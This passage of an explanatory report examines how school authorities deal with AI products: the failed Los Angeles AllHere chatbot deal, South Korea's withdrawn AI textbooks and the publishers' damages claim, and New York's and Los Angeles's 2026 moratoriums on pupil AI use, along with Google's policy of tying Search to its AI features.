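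Carvalho resigned on 21 June 2026. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr. Authorities have not explained what they are investigating, according to *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search and months on paid leave* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Winnipeg Free Press. No charges against either appear to have become public since. A search is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The FBI also investigated how the same district awarded contracts for its 2013 plan to give every pupil an iPad, and that inquiry ended without charges, according to Education Week (2026).

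Families still have no official explanation of the failure. In July 2024 Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts and expected it to finish in about three months. Ding and Watson (2026) noted in *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm* that, as of March 2026, there had been no public announcement about the task force. The 74 asked for the contract records in September 2024. Seventeen months later, the district emailed to ask whether the news outlet still wanted them.

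### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's education ministry announced in June 2023 that private publishers would build AI textbooks to analyse each pupil's level and pace and adjust lessons to match. The plan began with maths, English, computing and Korean for pupils with special needs in 2025, and would have added subjects including science and history by 2028.

Before the lessons began, the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had championed the textbooks, for declaring martial law in December 2024. The Assembly passed an earlier bill to strip the textbooks of their status, but the acting president vetoed it. Facing protests from teachers and parents, the ministry let each school decide whether to adopt the textbooks instead of making them compulsory.

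The textbooks reached classrooms in March 2025, and about 30% of schools adopted them. Auditors later found that between March and May, an average of 60% of pupils in those schools never logged in, and only 8.1% used the textbooks on ten or more days, according to Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*. If the adopting schools were of average size, about one in 40 of all pupils in the eligible classes used an AI textbook on ten or more days.

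On 4 August 2025, under a new president, South Korea's National Assembly passed an updated version of the vetoed bill. It limits the legal definition of a textbook to printed books and e-books, and classifies AI textbooks as supplementary material. Choi (2025), in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*, reported that schools would lose funding for their subscriptions. Some schools had secured money for the second semester, but a computing teacher said it was now almost impossible to use the textbooks in class. The ministry promised guidance for the autumn but had no detailed plan for winding down the programme.

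### What the programme cost

Reports of the cost range from 200 billion to 6.62 trillion won because they measure different things.

| Amount (won) | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 533.3 billion | Government money allocated for 2024 | Choi |
| 1.41 trillion | Public spending on preparation, 2023 to 2025, as auditors counted it | Herald Business |
| 1.93 to 6.62 trillion | A forecast of subscription fees, 2025 to 2028 | Herald Business |
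| 800 billion | Publishers' estimate of their own investment | Herald Business |
| About 200 billion | The publishers' joint damages claim of June 2026 | Herald Business |

The best figure for what the public spent is 1.41 trillion won, about $910 million at the June 2026 exchange rate. This probably includes the 2024 allocation, so adding the two would probably double-count it. The forecast assumed that the programme would continue to 2028, so schools will never pay most of the forecast amount. The claim of 200 billion won is about a quarter of what the publishers say they invested, partly because some of the biggest losers are not taking part. Dollar figures from different reports are not directly comparable, because the won fell between them. Choi converts 533.3 billion won to $385 million, but at the later rate it would be about $344 million.

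Public spending and private investment together come to about 2.2 trillion won, but this total probably overstates the waste. Some of the public money may have gone to publishers as fees, which would reduce their losses, and some may have paid for things that schools still use.

### The publishers' case and the government's

More than ten publishers filed the joint claim in Seoul on 22 or 23 June 2026. They argue that the state should compensate them for reversing its policy, because they spent heavily on development, certification and staff after the government assured them that the products would be official textbooks. *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch* (Hong, 2026) reports that Chunjae Education and Mirae N, which probably lost the most, are preparing separate suits. A constitutional complaint filed in November 2025 argues that the new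 law violated the principles of proportionality and protection of trust. That complaint could take two years or more and may not lead to any payment.

The publishers tried to keep the joint claim quiet because they still need to sell to the ministry and schools. Companies that depend on a government for income are in a weak position to make it keep its promises.

The government does not appear to have publicly answered the damages claim, but the reasons for the reversal are well known. Critics said that the ministry had rushed the textbooks in without enough teacher training, devices or protection for pupils' data, and that subscriptions would cost too much. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Publishers File Multi-Billion Won Damages Lawsuit Against Government* also mentions the fear that the textbooks would weaken pupils' literacy. The Board of Audit and Inspection found that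 the ministry had skipped a pilot phase and issued certification notices before setting the technical standards. The state could also argue that an elected legislature must be free to drop a policy, and that companies know this when they invest.

The audit supports the decision to stop, but it also supports the publishers' complaint that the ministry encouraged them to build products for a programme that was not ready. The hardest question for the court may be which decision caused the losses, because about 70% of schools had already declined the textbooks before the law changed in August. If only the August law counts, the publishers lost a much smaller market than they had planned for, and most pupils in it never logged in. Their claim is far stronger if the state is also responsible for abandoning compulsory use.

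### Who bore the loss

When AllHere, the vendor in Los Angeles, failed, the district lost about $3 million, less whatever the portal is worth. AllHere's investors, who had put in $12 million, probably lost more, and most of its roughly 50 employees lost their jobs. Few pupils relied on Ed, but if Whiteley is right, some pupils were exposed to a privacy risk that they did not know about and cannot reverse.

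In South Korea, the buyer withdrew after the vendors had delivered their textbooks. Taxpayers and publishers shared the loss. Chunjae's textbook company began a restructuring in March 2026 that could eliminate hundreds of jobs. Schools that had adopted the textbooks had to redo their autumn plans at short notice.

The publishers at least have a defendant that can pay. Los Angeles could have had an unanswerable case for breach of contract against AllHere and still recovered almost nothing. A district buying from a small company should therefore worry less about its right to sue than about how much of the district's money and data the vendor holds at any moment.

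### A short exit plan

1. Before signing, compare the contract with the vendor's income. If the contract is larger than the vendor's annual revenue, as it was for AllHere, ask for audited accounts and bank records. Company summaries are not enough, since prosecutors allege that AllHere's founder misled professional investors with false figures.
2. Pay monthly, after the work. Miami-Dade would have paid about $1.2 million for two years of its contract in equal instalments, some $400,000 less than it did. For software that the vendor has to build first, pay when pupils in ordinary classrooms are using it.
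3. Export the conversations, marks and teachers' materials every term, and open the files on a district computer. An export that nobody has tried to open may turn out to be useless after the vendor has gone.
4. Decide what pupils will use the next morning. Los Angeles had its portal. A school with an AI tutor could keep a set of practice exercises that work without the chat.
5. Name a member of staff who can suspend payments and take a final export if the vendor lays off staff, loses its chief executive or faces a serious complaint about data. That person should receive warnings like Whiteley's and have to answer them.
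6. Get written confirmation that the vendor and its model provider have deleted the data, while someone at the vendor can still sign it.

Smaller vendors will find some of this hard, because a company paid in arrears has to cover wages before the money arrives. Monthly payments might have made AllHere collapse sooner, but that would still have been better for the district than discovering the problem after paying $3 million.

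A government that asks companies to build something for it needs a different plan, because the risk is that the government itself will change its mind. South Korea could have piloted one subject for a year before publishers invested in the rest, and agreed in advance what it would pay them if it withdrew. Repaying half of the 800 billion won that publishers invested would cost twice the present claim. But the ministry would have known that cost before it expanded the programme, which would have given it a strong reason to start smaller. It could also have guaranteed subscriptions to the end of the school year, so that no teacher had to replace a textbook between semesters.

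## Can a school authority switch AI off?

A school authority can make a small vendor switch off AI, sometimes within weeks, but it has much less control over a company whose other products its schools depend on. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted pupils' use of AI in September 2026. Two months later Google announced that schools blocking its AI would lose Google Search.

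### How New York reached its moratorium

New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after the chatbot appeared in late 2022, then lifted the block in 2023.

The city's Panel for Educational Policy votes on school contracts. On 29 October 2025 it had three contracts for AI products before it, from Amira (the reading tutor), Lumi and Kiddom, and approved none of them. Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner who spoke against the contracts, wrote in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night* (2025) that Amira's had now been withdrawn or turned down three times. She also wrote that while she was on the school system's AI working group, an official refused to give the group a list of the AI products in schools, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors.

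Amira stayed in classrooms despite the missing approval. The company said in September 2026 that 222 schools were using it, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Schools may have it through an older citywide contract or through principals, who can make smaller purchases directly from a vendor. Either way, refusing a new contract does little to remove a product that schools already have.

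In March 2026 the Education Department published guidance that sorted uses of AI into barred, cautioned and allowed, and left most pupil use in the vague middle group. *Mamdani to New York City kids* (Gioino, 2026) describes the reaction. In April more than 250 experts and advocacy groups called for a five-year pause, and in June a majority of the City Council asked for two years. Chancellor Kamar Samuels, who runs the school system, later said the March policy had "missed the mark". On 2 September, eight days before term began, he and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year pause.

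### What the moratorium covers

The moratorium bars pupils from using generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request) in classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), this affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the school system. The moratorium also bans companion chatbots in every grade. The city exempts assistive technology for pupils with disabilities, tools for English learners and some computer-based assessments. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI but may not grade with it.

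In high schools, the city instead approved five tools for limited use. Up to 50,000 pupils, about 17% of the total, may use one of them under a teacher's supervision, in no more than five classes per school. One of the tools is Edia, the maths software that Wichita bought for three years. New York limits its use to 20 minutes a week.

The city has no clear way to enforce any of this. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy. Michael Mulgrew, president of the teachers' union, replied that the city should "start at the source", meaning the software, and not expect schools to work out afterwards whether a product breaks the rules. His objection seems right, because the city itself struggled to tell whether products broke the rules.

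### Thirty-eight products

The mayor said the city would discontinue more than 38 programs or disable their AI, but did not name them. After more than a month of requests, Chalkbeat obtained a list of 38 products and reported on it on 23 October in *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list includes widely used reading and maths curricula, assessment tools and a chatbot developed by the Education Department. Several companies said their products did not contain the kind of AI the policy prohibits and they did not know why the city had listed them.

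The table shows the status of some of the products as of late October, according to 商傳媒's *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports.

| Product | What it is | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All In Learning | Pupil assessment, in more than 100 city schools | The company turned off AI marking at once, and schools kept the product |
| Magma Math | Maths platform with AI hints | The company turned off the AI, and the city cleared the product on 5 October |
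| Amira | AI reading tutor | Barred outright, because it cannot work without AI |
| "Teaching Assistant" | The department's own chatbot, built with Microsoft and used in six schools | Stopped |
| Wordly | Translation for English learners | Listed, though the company says it uses no generative AI |
| Read180 and Arriba la Lectura | Reading programs from the publisher HMH | Listed, though HMH says they have no AI that pupils use |

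Some of the disagreement is about definitions. The policy bars only generative AI, and only when pupils use it directly, so a product can contain a lot of AI without breaking the rules. Translation software is an awkward case because it produces new text, but the city exempts tools for English learners. Education Week (2026) quotes an expert who expected "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a parent or teacher asks whether a tool is allowed.

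But the city also seems not to have known how some of the products worked. When it announced the policy, Mamdani's education adviser, Ailish Brady, said the city would turn off the AI in Amira and that HMH's AI would go too. HMH replied that its main elementary reading curriculum had no AI for pupils to use. By October the department had concluded that nothing useful would be left of Amira without its AI.

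New York City Public Schools says its approval process currently reviews data privacy and security. A reviewer can check both without finding out which features pupils see or whether a language model produces them. Haimson has warned the city not to take companies' word about AI and wants it to evaluate products independently. Independent evaluation would also help any companies the city has listed by mistake. A tester with a pupil's account could check most products in an afternoon, but not those where AI chooses the next exercise without any visible sign.

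Any such test would soon be out of date. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Samuels acknowledged schools may have more AI tools than the city has identified, because companies add features in updates. He said that vendors updating their products "absolutely must communicate that to us". A notice clause in their contracts would give that demand some force.

### Contracts that were already running

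New York's rule for existing contracts is to remove the AI if the vendor can turn it off, and to remove the whole product if not. When a reporter asked at the press conference whether the city was cancelling contracts, neither the mayor nor Brady answered the question, according to the transcript (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). Brady said only that the city would take products with inseparable AI "off the board".

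It remains unclear whether the city still pays for Amira, or pays full price for a maths platform that no longer gives hints. The city's right to stop paying depends on the terms of each contract.

The city also froze new purchases for nearly two months over the summer. Its technology, legal and contracts staff now do an extra review of every request for education software under $25,000. Elsewhere, purchases this small can escape scrutiny altogether. An official warned principals that the reviews would take some time.

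Los Angeles announced a moratorium on the same day as New York, at a meeting of the school board's committee on generative AI. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, reported that it covers all pupils, including those in high school, for the school year. It applies to AI use on district-owned devices. Earlier in the year, the district had limited screen time and stopped pupils in the two youngest grades from using digital devices. It had lost about $3 million on the AllHere chatbot two years before.

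A rule about devices is easier to apply than a list of products, because technicians can block a website without deciding whether a publisher's reading program contains generative AI. The rule does little about AI inside programs the district wants to keep, and it does not apply to pupils' own phones. Coverage of the announcement does not mention existing contracts. Banning a product does not end its contract, so the district presumably still owes the fees unless it has negotiated otherwise.

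### Google ties Search to AI

Both cities had to deal with Google Search, which now answers many questions with an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above the links and also has a conversational AI Mode. In August 2026 Common Sense Media pointed out that no parent, administrator or pupil could turn off the AI in Search. In its tests, Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing suicide risk, though Google disputes many of the results. Still, banning AI tutors does little to limit pupils' access to AI if the AI in Search will do their homework.

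On 3 November Google announced that it would turn off Search and its AI tools by default for school pupils' accounts from early 2027. Administrators can turn them back on, but a school that keeps the AI features off will not get Search either.

In *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, Rubin reports Google's explanation that AI is now part of the technology behind Search. Chris Phillips, who runs the company's education business, said that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms". The company also said it shares parents' and teachers' concern about pupils using AI as a shortcut.

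Mamdani accused Google of using monopoly power "to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that schools must either expose pupils to potentially harmful technology or lose an essential research tool. He gave Google until 30 November to respond. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported that Los Angeles board member Kelly Gonez called the policy "a very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage and said its timing was no coincidence.

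Google's switch for turning off AI in Search also turns off the search engine, but districts wanted to turn off only the AI. Some education nonprofits think Google has finally given districts the off switch they asked for and only explained it badly. They are partly right, because administrators have no official way to remove AI from Search until the policy takes effect, and off is a better default for children than on, the default Google chose for Gemini in August.

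Google's technical reason is only partly convincing. AI may well help to rank the results, and removing it from there could be difficult. But schools and filtering companies were already hiding the AI summary box from outside while leaving the ordinary links in place, and Google could presumably do this more reliably. Google may not want to maintain a separate version of Search for schools, which would be an understandable business reason, but it has not said so. In *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), a critic said that Google was trying to force people to use AI and that the policy made no sense for learning. The timing is consistent with an attempt to force AI use but does not prove it.

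### Working around Google

Months before Google's announcement, Fairfax County in Virginia, the ninth-largest US district, wrote a browser plug-in that hides AI answers in pupils' search results. Niles Community Schools in Michigan built a similar one and published it free, with instructions for installing it across a district. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, announced on 4 November that its filter blocks AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Los Angeles school district says it has disabled AI Overviews, reportedly with another company's app.

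These tools work, but Google can break them unintentionally. The instructions for the Niles plug-in warn that Google changes its search page frequently, so someone has to keep repairing the plug-in. From early 2027, a district that relies on a plug-in will have to switch Google's AI on to keep Search, and then hide the AI. A pupil who signs in to her school account at home in a different browser would probably see the AI answers. It is unclear whether Google will treat outside filters as blocking its AI features.

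Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, was surprised by the outcry because companies like hers have been adapting products for schools "for decades". She has a commercial interest in schools continuing to need filters, but her point is fair, since schools have long bought technology designed for other people.

The alternative is to switch to another search engine. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering this in mid-November, according to a New York Times report that Rubin cites. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, notes that a district would have to check a rival engine's own AI features, its privacy practices and whether it works with the school's other systems. Even so, Search is probably the easiest Google product for a school to give up. Chromebooks and Google Classroom would be far harder, because lessons, homework and pupils' accounts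 run through them.

This explains why New York could deal with Magma Math in a month but cannot do the same with Google. Magma Math would have lost the country's largest school system as a customer if it had refused to turn off its hints. Losing New York's searches would do Google little harm, and it knows the schools would still be using its laptops and classroom software. A district can reduce that dependence a little by making sure a second search engine already works on pupils' devices.

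Google had not withdrawn the policy by early December. Merod reported on 1 December that large school systems were taking a harder line. On 7 December, *A big fight over a little box of text* (Altavena, 2026) described continuing resistance from Chicago and Los Angeles. The parents from eight states who sued Google on 1 December want a court to decide what the districts have failed to negotiate. If a district does nothing, its pupils will lose all access to Google Search early next year.

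### What pupils lose

New York's pupils probably lose little measurable learning from a one-year pause, because the gains from AI tutors in American schools have been small and the city still allows practice software with the AI turned off. Amira may be a greater loss, but only for the few pupils who use it as much as its maker recommends.

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study without AI company sponsorship that showed benefits for elementary and middle school pupils. That is close to right, though the NUMI experiment is a partial exception.

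Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, objects that children from richer families will learn to use AI anyway while poor children in New York go without. His argument is stronger for familiarity with the technology than for test scores. The city's answer for high school pupils is only two 45-minute lessons on AI a year. It is harder to see how a year's delay would harm younger children, unless the city keeps renewing the pause.

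The ban also takes AI tools away from teachers. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor who opposes the blanket ban, said teachers were already using such tools to get faster feedback on pupils' work. All In Learning's schools now have to do without its AI marking, which means more work for teachers but removes the risk that an update changes every pupil's marks.

### What the authority gains

The clearest gain for the city is information. In 2025 Haimson's working group could not get a list of AI products, and in September 2026 officials admitted that they still had little hard data on AI use across 1,600 schools. The moratorium made the city draw up a list, however flawed, and companies respond to it. It also gave the city bargaining power over small vendors, as All In Learning and Magma Math showed. Kelly Clancy, the parent who campaigned for the pause, told Education Week that restrictions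 can push companies to remove the most problematic features.

Selective approval keeps more useful products in classrooms, but its value depends on the quality of the review. New York chose its five high school tools partly because they had passed its privacy and security check, and it says it still needs to build the capacity to judge whether software teaches effectively. It is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. Critics quoted in BK Reader's *Mixed Reactions About NYC's New AI Ban in Schools* wanted the city to postpone the pilots because it had not set evaluation criteria. They were right that the criteria should be set before the pilots begin.

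### Will New York learn anything from the year?

A moratorium does not by itself show how AI affects learning. New York's applied to every pupil up to eighth grade at once, which left no comparison group, and the new screen-time limits began at the same time. If scores rise next summer, nobody will be able to tell whether the moratorium, the screen-time limits or something else caused the increase.

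The city could still learn something from two comparisons. The first would compare reading results before and after the ban in the 222 schools that lost the Amira tutor with results in similar schools that never had it. The data should exist, because the moratorium exempts required reading assessments. The comparison would cost very little, but it would be rough, because schools that chose Amira may differ from the rest and many pupils may hardly have used it.

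The high school pilots offer a better one. Any high school can apply, and officials consider each application separately, so keen schools are likely to dominate. The city could instead ask schools to nominate twice as many classes as it has places for, and choose among them by lottery. If it divided the 50,000 places equally among the tools, each tool would have about 10,000 pupils, or some 330 classes of 30, and the same number of classes would go without it.

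A trial of that size could probably detect a gain of about 0.07 standard deviations, assuming that a fifth of the variation in scores lies between classes and that pupils' earlier scores explain half of the variation. At 20 minutes a week, pupils would spend 12 hours on Edia over a 36-week year. If an hour on Edia raised scores as much as an hour of practice did in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, the gain would be nearly 0.09 standard deviations, and the city would have a good chance of detecting it.

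The city has formed a Technology in Schools Coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and experts to recommend what happens next. Its report is due in April 2027, before the school year ends, so the coalition will have to advise on whether to continue the moratorium before it has a full year's results from either the ban or the pilots.
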